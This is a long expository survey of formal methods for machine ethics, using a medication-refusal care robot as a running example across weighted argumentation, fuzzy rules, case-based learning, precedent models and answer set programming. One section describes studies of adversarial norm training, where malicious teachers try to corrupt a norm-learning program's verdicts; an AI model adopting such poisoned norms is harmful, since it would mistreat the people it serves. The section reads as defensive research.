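The two attacks have the same weight in every row because each depends on both facts, so the weights never affect which principle defeats the other. In this example, the advice depends only on which score is larger, and a person could work it out without argumentation.

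### Is a refusal of 9 more than a risk of 7?

One score measures how likely and how serious the harm is, and the other measures how reluctant the patient is. Someone can rank refusals from hesitant to firm, and risks from slight to grave, without having any way to compare a refusal with a risk. Suppose a second nurse ranks refusals in the same order as the first but scores them more strictly, and gives this patient's refusal a 6. Both nurses are correct by their own scales, but the robot gives the drug with one nurse's scores and withholds it with the other's.

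By putting risk and refusal on one ten-point scale, the designer has already settled how much beneficence counts against autonomy, which undercuts the decision to leave the principles unweighted. A designer who wanted autonomy to count for more could score refusals higher.

The word "slightly" is also a problem, because calling the recommendation slight on the grounds that 9 is close to 7 requires a scale on which that distance means something. According to *we should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, a 2025 paper on measurement, a scale is quantitative only if the differences between its values are meaningful, as they are when one object is 5°C warmer than another. Taking minimums and maximums uses only the order of the scores.

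Perhaps the two considerations have no exact order. The philosopher Ruth Chang has suggested that two things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. If risk and refusal are on a par, a small increase in the risk need not make it outweigh the refusal. Two numbers can only be equal or one greater than the other, so if both scores are 7, raising the risk to 8 always makes it outweigh the refusal. Tucker, in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons*, argues that parity alone can't resolve all the paradoxes that arise when each reason has a single weight.

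Even the risk score is uncertain. Baldi and colleagues report that an existing risk assessment system rates a patient in her condition at 95 percent, but they assume 0.7 for the weighted example. With a risk score of 95 and a refusal score of 90, the advice would be to give the drug. The single number also leaves out a reason the patient might want to contest. Her reduced mental capacity raises the risk score, which favours giving the drug, but doesn't change the score for her refusal.

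### The edit that numbers brought with them

In the unweighted program, the fact about risk was `risk(high)`. For the weighted version, Baldi and colleagues replaced it with `risk`. This changed three of the six lines, so the elaboration was not additive.

The framework did not force the edit. It stores weights separately from rules, so a designer could have kept `risk(high)` and added two lines:

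```
weight(risk(high), 7).
weight(refuses, 9).
```

The results would be the same, although "high risk, to degree 7" is awkward to explain to a patient. Storing weights this way lets a designer make a duty a matter of degree without rewriting the rules that mention it.

Dropping the word "high" also widened the rules. A refusal used to create a dilemma only if the patient was at high risk, but now a risk of 1 is enough to trigger both attacks. With a budget of zero, the program returns the same two extensions for a patient with that score as for one in mortal danger.

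### Two weights for each reason

Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025) separates how much each reason matters from how reasons combine into a verdict, two questions that a score merges. Deciding what to do requires answering both. Tucker also argues that each reason needs more than one weight. Suppose someone can buy a nice dinner or do more good by giving the money to an effective charity. Most people think either is permissible, but if each reason had only one weight, the option with the weightier reasons would be required.

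Tucker's explanation is that the pleasure of the dinner is good at making an act permissible and poor at making it required. He calls the first its justifying weight and the second its requiring weight. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, turn this into a formal test. Write J(A, B) for the total justifying weight of the reasons for A over B, and R(A, B) for their total requiring weight:

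```
A is permissible against B   if   J(A, B) ≥ R(B, A)
A is permissible             if   it is permissible against every alternative
```

Each option becomes an argument, and A attacks B when B is not permissible against A. The permissible options are those that nothing attacks.

In the medication dilemma, the test can show that the risk justifies overriding the patient's refusal without requiring it, a verdict that one number can't express. Suppose the refusal has a requiring weight and a justifying weight of 9, while the risk has a requiring weight of 7 and a justifying weight of 9. Giving the drug is then permissible, since 9 ≥ 9, and so is withholding it, since 9 ≥ 7.

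Yu and colleagues illustrate the test with a puzzle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. Tucker's weights are:

| First option, second option | First: justifying, requiring | Second: justifying, requiring | Permissible in this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
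| café, watch | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | café only |
| café, rescue | 525, 25 | 100, 100 | both |
| rescue, watch | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | both |

Going to the café and attempting the rescue are both permissible, but breaking the promise just to watch is not. Avoiding the burns is worth 500, but this counts only against the rescue, because the other two options avoid them.

### What it takes to add an option

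How easily someone can extend such a system depends on what stays fixed from one comparison to the next. Yu and colleagues define three properties:

- **Reason independence:** an option brings the same reasons to every comparison.
- **Ground independence:** each option has a fixed list of considerations in its favour, and a comparison ignores any that the two options share.
- **Weight independence:** a reason that appears in several comparisons has the same weights in each.

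The weights for the burning building fit the second and third properties but not the first. If the first property were imposed, watching would keep its weight of 500 against going to the café, where the promise has a requiring weight of only 25. It would then be permissible to break the promise in order to watch.

Ground and weight independence let a designer add an option by listing its considerations and their weights once, instead of having to assess it separately against every existing option. Yu and colleagues prove that at least one option is permissible if reason and weight independence hold and every reason has more justifying than requiring weight. Without independence, three options can form a cycle in which each beats the next, leaving none permissible.

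Their example of a custody case shows what happens when the weights are not independent. The child has a stronger bond with the father, and the mother lives in a better school district. At first the judge can choose only between the parents, and both choices are permissible. Then one parent asks for shared custody, which brings in a new consideration, how well the parents cooperate:

| Consideration | For | Against | Justifying | Requiring |
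|---|---|---|---|---|
| bond | father | mother | 7 | 3 |
| school | mother | father | 6 | 2 |
| bond | father | shared | 5 | 3 |
| school | mother | shared | 5 | 2 |
| cooperation | shared | father | 1 | 4 |
| cooperation | shared | mother | 1 | 4 |

The first two rows are the original ones, so the change only adds rows. But two of the four new rows reassess old considerations. The bond justifies custody for the father with a weight of 7 when the alternative is custody for the mother, but only 5 when the alternative is sharing. The reason could be that sharing would preserve part of the bond, but the numbers don't record this. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) defends weights that vary with context in this way. A system that uses such weights should explain to people why each one varies.

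Shared custody is not permissible because its justifying weight of 1 is less than the requiring weight of 3 on the father's side and 2 on the mother's. A justifying weight of 3 would have made it permissible. Between the two parents, the father wins because his justifying weight exceeds the mother's requiring weight by 5, while her justifying weight exceeds his requiring weight by only 3. Yu and colleagues say that their weights are illustrative. In a real case, a parent would want to know why good cooperation counts so strongly against sole custody but so weakly in favour of sharing.

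### Fuzzy norms

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, with a degree between 0 and 1. In the curtain rule, the robot must open the curtains for an undressed user who asks for it if she is highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, each with three levels. Rules assign a distress value of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 to each combination of levels. The robot averages those values, counting each rule according to how well the user's readings fit it:

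```
distress = Σ (value of rule i × fit of rule i) / Σ (fit of rule i)
```

In their example the result is 0.635. The threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

They describe scores above 0.6 as dominated by high distress, but 0.635 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.8, and if only medium and high rules apply, the high rules contribute 45 percent of the total fit. A threshold of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed. The readings may also not measure distress. One rule infers high distress from old age, high blood pressure, a fast heart rate and a high temperature, which could equally describe a calm woman with a fever.

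Extending the table is laborious. Assadi and Inverardi count up to 243 possible rules, but that includes all three distress values for each combination of readings. A consistent table needs only one value for each of the 81 combinations. Adding pain as a fifth reading with three levels would triple the number of combinations to 243, and someone would have to check whether each existing rule holds at every level of pain.

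Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, apply fuzzy rules to the patient who refuses her medicine. The robot accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Each rule has a certainty factor, and the strength of its conclusion is the degree of its weakest condition multiplied by that factor. If a patient's condition is severe to degree 0.9 and her mental state is bad to degree 0.8, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 puts her at high risk to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The robot then tries again at once, however firmly she refused, because the strength of a refusal is not an input.

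A comparison with a reference version based on expert knowledge showed that this model omitted the long-term consequences of not taking the drug. Including this factor changed all three decision rules. The rule for accepting a refusal gained a condition, the rule for trying later gained two alternatives, and all three rules received new certainty factors.

The revised model then failed one of its tests. For a patient at low risk with medium long-term consequences, the experts expected "try again later" to have a strength above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the model still contained errors. But no patient at low risk could pass under their formula, because the conclusion depends on two successive rules with factors of 0.8, and even complete certainty about the inputs yields only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Splitting one rule into two steps can therefore weaken a conclusion even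 when the reasons for it stay the same.

### Numbers or an order in words

One argument for weights is that the strength of a duty varies. In one of Tucker's examples, Javon has promised to drive a friend to the airport. He may cancel to rush his child to hospital, but not because the petrol will cost two cents more than he expected. Somewhere between two cents and a ruinous sum, the extra cost becomes a good enough reason to cancel. A list of duties in order of importance can't represent that threshold.

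Strict orderings are easier to explain than numerical weights. Baldi and colleagues describe ETHAN, a system for civil aviation that ranks four principles: do not harm people, animals, the system itself or property. Anyone can understand an explanation based on that list. They also cite a proposal from medical ethics to balance benefits against harms first, and then give priority to duties that do not depend on consequences. If respect for autonomy is one of those duties, no risk can outweigh a patient's refusal, however serious the risk is.

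An ordering can take degrees into account, though, if it ranks particular strengths of each consideration:

```
hesitant refusal < high risk < firm refusal < grave risk
```

This line reproduces the advice for a risk of 7 against refusals of 9 and 6, and for a risk of 95 against a refusal of 90. Dropping the numbers loses nothing, because minimums and maximums depend only on order. The line also makes explicit a comparison that was implicit in the two scales, so an ethics committee can ask whether a grave risk should outrank the firm refusal of a patient who understands her situation.

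Adding a consideration to such a ranking takes more thought than giving it a score. To rank severe pain, someone has to decide whether it matters more than a high risk and less than a firm refusal. A designer who instead gives it an 8 settles those comparisons without anyone having considered them.

Ranking reasons in words works badly when several reasons add up. Suppose there are two reasons to give a drug, with weights of 7 and 5, and one reason to withhold it, with a weight of 9. A system that uses only the strongest reason withholds the drug, while one that adds the weights gives it, by 12 to 9. To get the second result from a ranking, a designer would have to rank combinations of reasons, and ten reasons can form 1,023 combinations. Addition handles every combination with one formula, but only if the numbers measure how strong the reasons are, not just their rank.

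A system that uses numbers can at least report where its advice would change. A robot that tells a nurse to withhold a drug because the patient's refusal scored 9 gives her little basis for judging the advice. If it adds that it would give the drug for any refusal below 7, she can consider whether this patient's refusal is that weak.

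## Learning principles from judged cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind their judgement. A nurse may be sure that the robot should call someone if a patient refuses her heart drug, but leave her alone if she refuses a headache tablet. The nurse may still not know what scores to give the two refusals. Some systems therefore ask people for verdicts on cases and derive the rules or priorities from those verdicts, so a designer can extend the system by adding a case.

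### Scores and lower bounds

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed the eldercare robot that can warn a patient and then notify an overseer. As Liao and colleagues describe it, the robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused her medicine. A decision tree uses these perceptions to score each of six actions on seven duties, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction. The tree was trained on an ethicist's examples, so the scores already contain part of the moral judgement.

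To rank the actions, the robot uses a principle made of ten clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for every duty, and action a is preferable to action b if the differences between their scores meet all the bounds in at least one clause:

```
p(a, b)   if, for some clause u and every duty d,
          score(a, d) − score(b, d) ≥ u(d)
```

Suppose it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the battery is full. The robot compares warning her with charging its battery. The last column gives the bounds in the seventh clause, u7:

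| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Bound in u7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every difference meets its bound, so warning is preferable to charging. No clause supports the opposite ranking. Warning is also preferable to the other four actions, so the robot warns her.

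A reader can learn more from the ten clauses than from this one decision. A bound of −4 excludes nothing, because two scores between −2 and 2 cannot differ by more than 4. Only two clauses, u1 and u2, allow the preferred action to do worse on minimising harm, and both require it to do better on preventing immobility. Greater respect for autonomy alone can therefore never make up for even slightly more harm. An ethics committee might well object to that, and could do so before the robot was used with patients.

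### When two cases contradict each other

The Andersons' program GenEth learns such principles in dialogue with ethicists. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background facts. The ethicists choose the better of two actions in each case, and the program uses only cases on which they agree. GenEth starts with every bound at its lowest possible value and raises selected bounds until the principle reproduces all the verdicts and none of their opposites.

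Here is a small example with two duties, protecting the patient and respecting her autonomy. A patient refuses a tablet for a mild headache:

| Action | Protect | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| notify the overseer | 1 | −1 |
| accept the refusal | −1 | 1 |
| difference | 2 | −2 |

The ethicists prefer to accept one patient's refusal, but they prefer to notify the overseer when another patient refuses a heart drug. If every score has to be −1, 0 or 1, the second case can have the same score differences as the first, 2 and −2. No set of bounds on the differences can then reproduce both verdicts, because the same pair of numbers has to pass in one case and fail in the other.

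GenEth's users can resolve the contradiction by widening the range of scores. If notifying scores 2 on protection in the heart case and accepting scores −2, the difference becomes 4. Raising the bounds only as far as the two cases require then gives:

```
k1:   protect ≥  3,   autonomy ≥ −2
k2:   protect ≥ −3,   autonomy ≥ −1
```

Clause k1 covers notifying in the heart case, and k2 covers accepting the refusal of the headache tablet.

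A wider range does not always help. Suppose two patients refuse the same heart drug with the same risk and firmness, but the ethicists want the robot to notify the overseer only about the second, because she had asked it to do so if she ever refused. The scores do not include a duty to honour commitments, so the ethicists have to add one and decide how the earlier cases score on it. They can default to zero, but that is wrong for any earlier case that involved a promise nobody thought worth recording.

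Two cases are also too few to teach the principle some obvious things. If two actions respect autonomy equally and one protects the patient better by 2 points, k2 ranks each above the other. In the Andersons' system this means that neither is preferable, so the robot could take the worse one. A third case that favours the safer action raises the autonomy bound in k2 from −1 to 1 and adds another clause:

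```
k3:   protect ≥ −1,   autonomy ≥ −1
```

The ethicists have added only a case, but GenEth has edited one rule and written another. k3 still produces a tie if the safer action is better by only 1 point.

All this relies on the ethicists' intuitions. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, see it as a weakness that the Andersons' system must deal with conflicting intuitions. They instead derive ethical principles from formal conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent. Awad, Anderson and colleagues, in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, keep the learning method but widen the group of judges to include the public. They propose asking people about short stories that involve conflicting values and extracting principles from their answers.

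### Turning the ranking into arguments

In the assumption-based translation that Liao and the Andersons made so that the robot could explain its choices, each row of scores becomes an assumption that those consequences are acceptable, written here as `ok`. Some rules lead from an acceptable row to its action, and others let one row defeat another by means of a clause:

```
warn         ←  ok(warn)
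charge       ←  ok(charge)
¬ok(charge)  ←  u7, ok(warn)
```

In the medication example, this produces ten arguments and a single extension, in which the robot warns the patient. The explanation for warning her is that no argument attacks the assumption `ok(warn)`. The explanation for not charging is that u7 and the scores for warning defeat `ok(charge)`. Liao and colleagues paraphrase this as saying that preventing some harm, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to improving the robot's readiness. Both actions score −1 on doing good, so the explanation omits that duty.

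The explanation is correct but understates the rule. Under u7, the robot would have preferred the warning even if warning the patient had violated their autonomy as much as the scale allows. Clause u10 also ranks warning above charging, so the explanation could have cited u10 instead.

Liao and colleagues offer a proof that the arguments match the robot's choices. But when at least one action satisfies a duty, their translation leaves out every action that satisfies none, on the ground that such actions are less preferable, which is not always true. Suppose the robot can stand still, which scores 0 on every duty, or charge, which scores 1 on readiness and −2 on minimising harm. The robot prefers to stand still under u7, but the arguments justify charging because the translation leaves out standing still. A designer could avoid the mismatch by including every action.

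The arguments can also help the robot when its perceptions conflict. In one example, the battery appears both low and fully charged, and the robot knows that it is abnormal. The reading "fully charged" counts against "low" only if the battery is normal, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. Charging then scores 2 on readiness instead of 1. Liao and colleagues state that the rules for comparing actions stay the same, but one more rule should follow from their numbers. Charging now beats returning to the waiting position under u9, while returning still beats charging under u4. The robot still warns the patient, but these two actions, which previously had a clear order, are now tied.

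### Cases as precedents

GenEth compresses its cases into a principle, whereas in common-law countries such as England the earlier decisions themselves constrain later ones. Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms in this second way. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes Canavotto's summary of the approach, on which the philosopher Eric Pacuit also works. People build up the body of norms by deciding one case at a time, and many people can contribute. One possible use is in a robot childminder.

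The approach relies on Horty's reason model of precedent. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent in this model as a set of facts, an outcome and a reason. The reason consists of facts that favour the outcome and that the judge considered sufficient for it, given all the opposing facts. Each decision therefore ranks its reason above the opposing facts in that case. A new decision is acceptable if its ranking does not contradict the earlier rankings.

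Suppose a nurse judges cases for the care robot. A high risk favours notifying the overseer, while a patient's firm refusal and her ability to explain it favour accepting her decision.

```
Case 1   facts:      high_risk, firm_refusal
         outcome:    notify
         reason:     high_risk
         priority:   {high_risk} > {firm_refusal}

Case 2   facts:      high_risk, firm_refusal, explains_why
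         outcome:    accept
```

Whether the nurse may decide Case 2 this way depends on her reason:

| Reason for accepting | Priority it would add | Consistent with Case 1? |
|---|---|---|
| firm_refusal | {firm_refusal} > {high_risk} | no, it reverses the earlier priority |
| explains_why | {explains_why} > {high_risk} | yes |

If she gives the second reason, the robot has two priorities and can apply them to new patients. A third patient is at high risk, refuses firmly, gives no explanation and is also confused, which is a further reason to notify. The robot should notify, because the reasons for doing so are at least as strong as in Case 1. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori. A fourth patient is just as confused but explains why she refuses. The robot has to ask what to do, because nobody has yet weighed confusion against an explanation in either case.

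In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that two apparently different accounts of precedent are equivalent. In one, courts modify earlier rules, and in the other, they build up a shared priority order among reasons. For the care robot, one could describe Case 2 as changing "notify if the risk is high" to "notify if the risk is high, unless the patient explains her refusal", or as adding `{explains_why} > {high_risk}`. Both descriptions allow the same later decisions, but only the second is an additive elaboration.

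Facts such as `firm_refusal` already involve interpretation. Canavotto and Horty later extended the model to hierarchies, in which intermediate factors lie between basic facts and the main issue. A nurse could then decide what counts as a refusal separately from how to respond to one, as with the linked tables. Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors play no part in how precedents constrain decisions, but Canavotto and Horty defend the opposite view in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*.

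Someone still has to extract the facts and reasons from what people write. WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* describes a project, co-led by Horty, that combines large language models with logic and legal reasoning to acquire norms. The project aims to avoid both the labour of encoding norms by hand and the uncertainty about what a purely statistical method has learned.

### Learning rules from a code of conduct

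An organisation's written principles may be too vague to apply. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi use the example of a customer service code that requires confidentiality, accuracy and accountability. People label particular replies to customers as ethical or unethical, and a program called XHAIL searches for rules that fit the labels.

In the main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. The label is "unethical". XHAIL collects the facts about each unethical reply, replaces the particular reply with a variable, and deletes as many conditions as it can while still classifying every example correctly. From three unethical and two acceptable replies it learned:

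```
unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The rule is easy to read and looks sensible, but the five examples do not establish that it needs both conditions. All three unethical replies are irrelevant slogans, and both acceptable ones are relevant and contain no slogan. Either condition alone would separate them, and XHAIL is supposed to prefer shorter rules. If the rule used only the slogan condition, it would classify a truthful "yes" as unethical when a customer asks whether a product is good for the environment. To rule that out, the ethicist needs to add a case of a relevant slogan, labelled as acceptable.

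Two further cases produced two more rules. One makes it unethical to give customers damaging information about a competitor, even if it is true. It comes from a case in which an employee mentioned a rival's substandard materials to win a sale, but it would equally condemn an employee who warned a customer that a rival's heater could catch fire. The other concerns confidentiality:

```
unethical(tell(V2, infoabout(V2))) ←
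    not authorized(tell(V1, infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

As printed, this rule makes it wrong to tell a client about herself whenever some client lacks permission to hear it, but not to tell one client about another, which is the breach the rule came from. The first `V2` should presumably be `V1`. A reader can find this mistake by checking one line, but could not if the program had stored it in numerical weights.

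Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2 as the Andersons do, so their method uses facts about each case instead. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a phrase is a "sensitive slogan". Their learning program, XHAIL, also has to relearn its rules from all the examples whenever someone adds a case, and it scales poorly to large numbers of examples. Learning one rule took 1.7 seconds, and learning all three took 9.4 seconds. They planned to switch to a program that revises its existing rules as new examples arrive.

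### A robot that learns reasons from correction

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives such an agent a reasoning unit that learns from cases. In the test world, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge between two shores. People may be standing on the bridge, and a collision could push them into the water. Others may already have fallen in and will drown unless the agent rescues them.

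At first the agent may know nothing about drowning people and continue with its delivery. A moral judge, such as a group of stakeholders, then tells it that it had a reason to rescue someone. The agent adds a default rule linking that fact to an obligation. It can learn in the same way not to push people off the bridge, and which obligation comes first when it cannot fulfil both:

```
d1:   person_in_water    →  rescue
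d2:   person_on_bridge   →  do_not_push
      d1 > d2
```

Separate components carry out the obligations. For a prohibition, the agent can use a shield that blocks forbidden actions before the agent takes them. For a rescue, it uses a neural network trained for that task. The rules can therefore explain why the agent left its package to save someone, but not why the network took a particular path to the water.

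Dargasz built a prototype in which a rule-based program acts as the moral judge. In initial tests, the agent learned reasons from the judge's feedback and behaved in accordance with the obligations it inferred. Dargasz also compared the approach with a popular alternative that balances moral and practical rewards, and found the results promising. But Dargasz acknowledges in the thesis that the reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities.

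The priority shows this limitation most clearly. Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it ranks rescue first and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. Many people would disagree, especially if the person it pushes then drowns. The order `d1 > d2` is also the same whether one person is on the bridge or five, so if the judge wants a different verdict for five, the agent needs another rule that mentions the number. In the precedent model, the nurse could make such a distinction by deciding one case.

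### Earlier verdicts and the cases behind them

Adding a case is easy in all these systems, but its effects on earlier verdicts differ. GenEth and XHAIL look for rules that fit every example, old and new, so they preserve the verdicts that people gave. The verdicts that the rules gave in other situations may change. For example, a patient whose case was not among the training examples may get a different decision after the ethicists add a case about someone else.

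The precedent model gives a stronger guarantee. If the existing cases require the robot to notify the overseer when a certain combination of facts holds, accepting the refusal would contradict those cases, and it will still contradict them however many consistent cases are added. Case 2 did not reverse anything in Case 1, because Case 1 had not settled what to do about patients who explain their refusal.

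| Approach | What a new case can change | What the system can cite |
|---|---|---|
| GenEth | bounds, clauses and scores, and so verdicts in situations that nobody has judged | the clause |
| Precedents | only verdicts that earlier cases left open | the earlier case and its reason |
| XHAIL | all learned rules, though they must still fit the examples | the rule |
| Reason-based reinforcement learning | every verdict to which the new rule or priority applies | the rule and the priority |

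Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not represented the link between the Andersons' principle and the cases it came from, and expect that doing so would improve the explanations. A simple partial remedy would be for the system to keep the training cases and list those that satisfy the clause it used. But several cases may satisfy u7, so a patient who asks which decision led to hers might get a list of twenty, none of them much like her own. The list would also omit the cases that u7's bounds were raised to exclude.

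By citing precedents, the robot can tell the confused third patient's family that it is following Case 1, in which the nurse ranked a high risk above a firm refusal. The family can object that the cases differ, and they know what kind of difference would support their objection. For example, if the patient did explain her refusal, Case 1 no longer settles the matter.

### Wrong and malicious teaching

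The guarantee protects bad precedents as well as good ones. If a nurse decides Case 1 wrongly, adding later cases cannot correct the error for patients with the same facts. Someone has to overrule Case 1 by removing or replacing its entry.

A case that contradicts the others causes a different problem. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one lawsuit but loses a second, even though the facts of the second favour the plaintiff more strongly. A third lawsuit can then fall under both precedents, which require opposite outcomes. According to *When Precedents Clash* (2024), in some models an inconsistent set of cases forces no new decision at all. One careless entry could then leave the robot without guidance on unrelated matters. The paper instead discards a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher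 court. A care home could adopt this approach by ranking its ethics committee above the nurses on each ward.

Neither remedy helps if most of the teaching is bad. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) tests a program that learns norms from what people tell it and weighs the evidence when they disagree. The program also has five fixed moral axioms. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. The program adopts any verdict that follows from an axiom, whatever people have said, and otherwise adopts what it has learned. For example, it can derive that kicking a dog is wrong because it harms the dog, and it keeps that verdict however often people tell it that kicking dogs is good.

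Their test uses descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development, such as hitting people and eating with one's fingers. They trained the program in an "Inverted World", where everything on the list is obligatory, and then asked it about 34 moral offences and 75 breaches of convention:

| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts that withstood the false teaching | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
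| Inverted conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked all 27 cases of false teaching that contradicted a prohibition, but only one in seven of those that contradicted the duty to help. A ban on harm rules out kicking, but a duty to help does not require sharing, because one can help in other ways. The program could therefore learn that sharing is wrong. This is a serious gap for a care robot, since much of its work is helping.

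The test also favoured the axioms in some ways. Where the original studies disagreed on whether an offence was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that matched their axioms, and they added missing concepts to the program's background knowledge by hand. The false teaching changed only the evaluations, not the facts. Someone could also mislead a robot by teaching it a false fact, such as that a double dose is harmless, without persuading it that harm is good.

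Fixed axioms also limit what honest teachers can add. The program failed to learn only one convention, that pupils should talk back to their teachers, because its background knowledge linked talking back with harm. A care robot that classifies an injection as harm would likewise reject the lesson that injections are acceptable, however many nurses taught it. Olson and Forbus discuss a similar conflict over a surgeon who has to cut a patient to cure her, and they welcome the contradiction as a sign of a genuine dilemma. They suggest resolving such cases by comparing degrees of harm. Until someone adds that comparison, a designer has to change either the axiom or the robot's definition of harm before it will give the injection.

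## What a new rule does to earlier decisions and explanations

A nurse who adds a consistent precedent cannot overturn a verdict that the earlier cases settled, but someone who adds a default rule might. Under Costello's definition of elaboration tolerance, a program is more tolerant if additions can overturn more of its conclusions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) presents the same property as a strength. Its framework accepts new norms that may conflict with old ones, and it retracts conclusions when new information challenges them. The designer of a care robot, however, wants a new rule to withdraw exactly the conclusions she intended.

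### Three harmless-looking lines

Suppose the robot notifies a nurse when a patient misses a dose and nobody is with her:

```
missed.   cleaner_in.
notify ← missed, alone.
alone  ← not company.
```

A colleague working on the robot's manners wants it to avoid private subjects when someone else is in the room, and adds `company ← cleaner_in`. The system can then no longer derive `alone`, so it no longer derives `notify`. The new line doesn't mention doses or nurses, and its author had no reason to look at the rule about them.

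Now suppose two patients call at once, and the robot helps Ann unless it is helping Ben:

```
calls(ann).   calls(ben).
help(ann) ← calls(ann), not help(ben).
```

Someone notices that there is no rule for helping Ben and adds the matching one, `help(ben) ← calls(ben), not help(ann)`. The program now has two answer sets. If the robot acts on whichever answer set its solver finds first, it may go on helping Ann for months before anyone notices that the rules no longer require it.

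In the last program, the robot gives a drug that is due unless the patient is drowsy:

```
due.
give ← due, not drowsy.
```

The drug causes drowsiness, so someone adds `drowsy ← give`. A candidate set that contains `give` must now also contain `drowsy`, and the test for answer sets then deletes the only rule that supports `give`, because that rule requires `drowsy` to be absent. If the set leaves out `give`, nothing supports `drowsy`, so that same rule produces `give`. The program therefore has no answer set. Both rules are sensible, but `drowsy` means drowsy before the dose in the original rule and drowsy after it in the new one.

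| Added line | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|
| `company ← cleaner_in` | notify the nurse | none about the nurse |
| `help(ben) ← calls(ben), not help(ann)` | help Ann | help Ann in one answer set, Ben in the other |
| `drowsy ← give` | give the drug | no answer set |

The last line disrupts the most decisions. If the same file contains the rules about curtains and missed doses, the system loses its verdicts on those too.

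### Permitted, or permitted unless forbidden

Adding a rule can also reveal a difference between programs that previously gave the same answer. The programs `permitted.` and `permitted ← not forbidden.` both have {permitted} as their only answer set. Adding the fact `forbidden` to each changes the answer sets to {permitted, forbidden} and {forbidden}, respectively. The permission remains in the first program, even though the ban contradicts it, because it is stated as a fact. The second program loses the permission because it derived it only from the absence of a ban.

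A ward manager at a care home might add a general ban that conflicts with an earlier permission for the robot to enter bedrooms at night. If a patient's family negotiated that permission, the ban should probably not remove it, and someone should be told about the conflict. If nobody had thought about bedrooms, the ban should override the permission.

The two versions of the permission are not strongly equivalent, because adding the same line to both gives them different answer sets. Nobody can establish strong equivalence by trying every possible addition, since there are infinitely many. Lierler (2019), in *Strong Equivalence and Program's Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between Logic Programs*, recalls that Vladimir Lifschitz and colleagues solved this problem in 2001 by showing that strong equivalence amounts to ordinary equivalence in the logic of here-and-there, which lies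 between classical and intuitionistic logic.

In practice, one takes each set T of atoms and simplifies the program as in the test for answer sets. If T satisfies the simplified rules, one lists every subset of T that also satisfies them. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when their lists match:

| T | `permitted.` | `permitted ← not forbidden.` |
|---|---|---|
| {} | nothing | nothing |
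| {permitted} | {permitted} | {permitted} |
| {forbidden} | nothing | {}, {forbidden} |
| {permitted, forbidden} | {permitted}, {permitted, forbidden} | all four subsets |

The lists already differ at {forbidden}, which is also the addition that separates the programs.

A robot in use mostly receives new facts, while its rules stay the same. Two programs are uniformly equivalent if they give the same results whatever facts someone adds to both. *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming* recommends this weaker relation for comparing the parts of a modular program. But *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023), a bachelor's thesis on checking such relations by computer, shows that uniformly equivalent programs can still give different results when someone adds the same rule to both.

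A care home could easily run into this. One designer writes `give.` and another, to be thorough, writes two lines:

```
give ← supervised.
give ← not supervised.
```

Whatever facts the robot observes, both programs conclude `give`. The home then adds the rule `supervised ← give`, which requires a nurse to supervise whenever the robot gives the drug. The one-line program now has the answer set {give, supervised}. The two-line program has no answer set, because once `supervised` is in the set, `give` and `supervised` can each be derived only from the other. Testing both programs on every possible combination of facts before adding the rule would not have revealed this difference.

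### Dividing the program into layers

Lifschitz and Turner (1994), in *Splitting a Logic Program*, showed how to protect one part of a program from additions to another. Take a set U of atoms such that every rule with its head in U mentions only atoms in U. Those rules form the bottom of the program, and the remaining rules form the top. One can then compute the answer sets in two steps:

1. Find an answer set X of the bottom.
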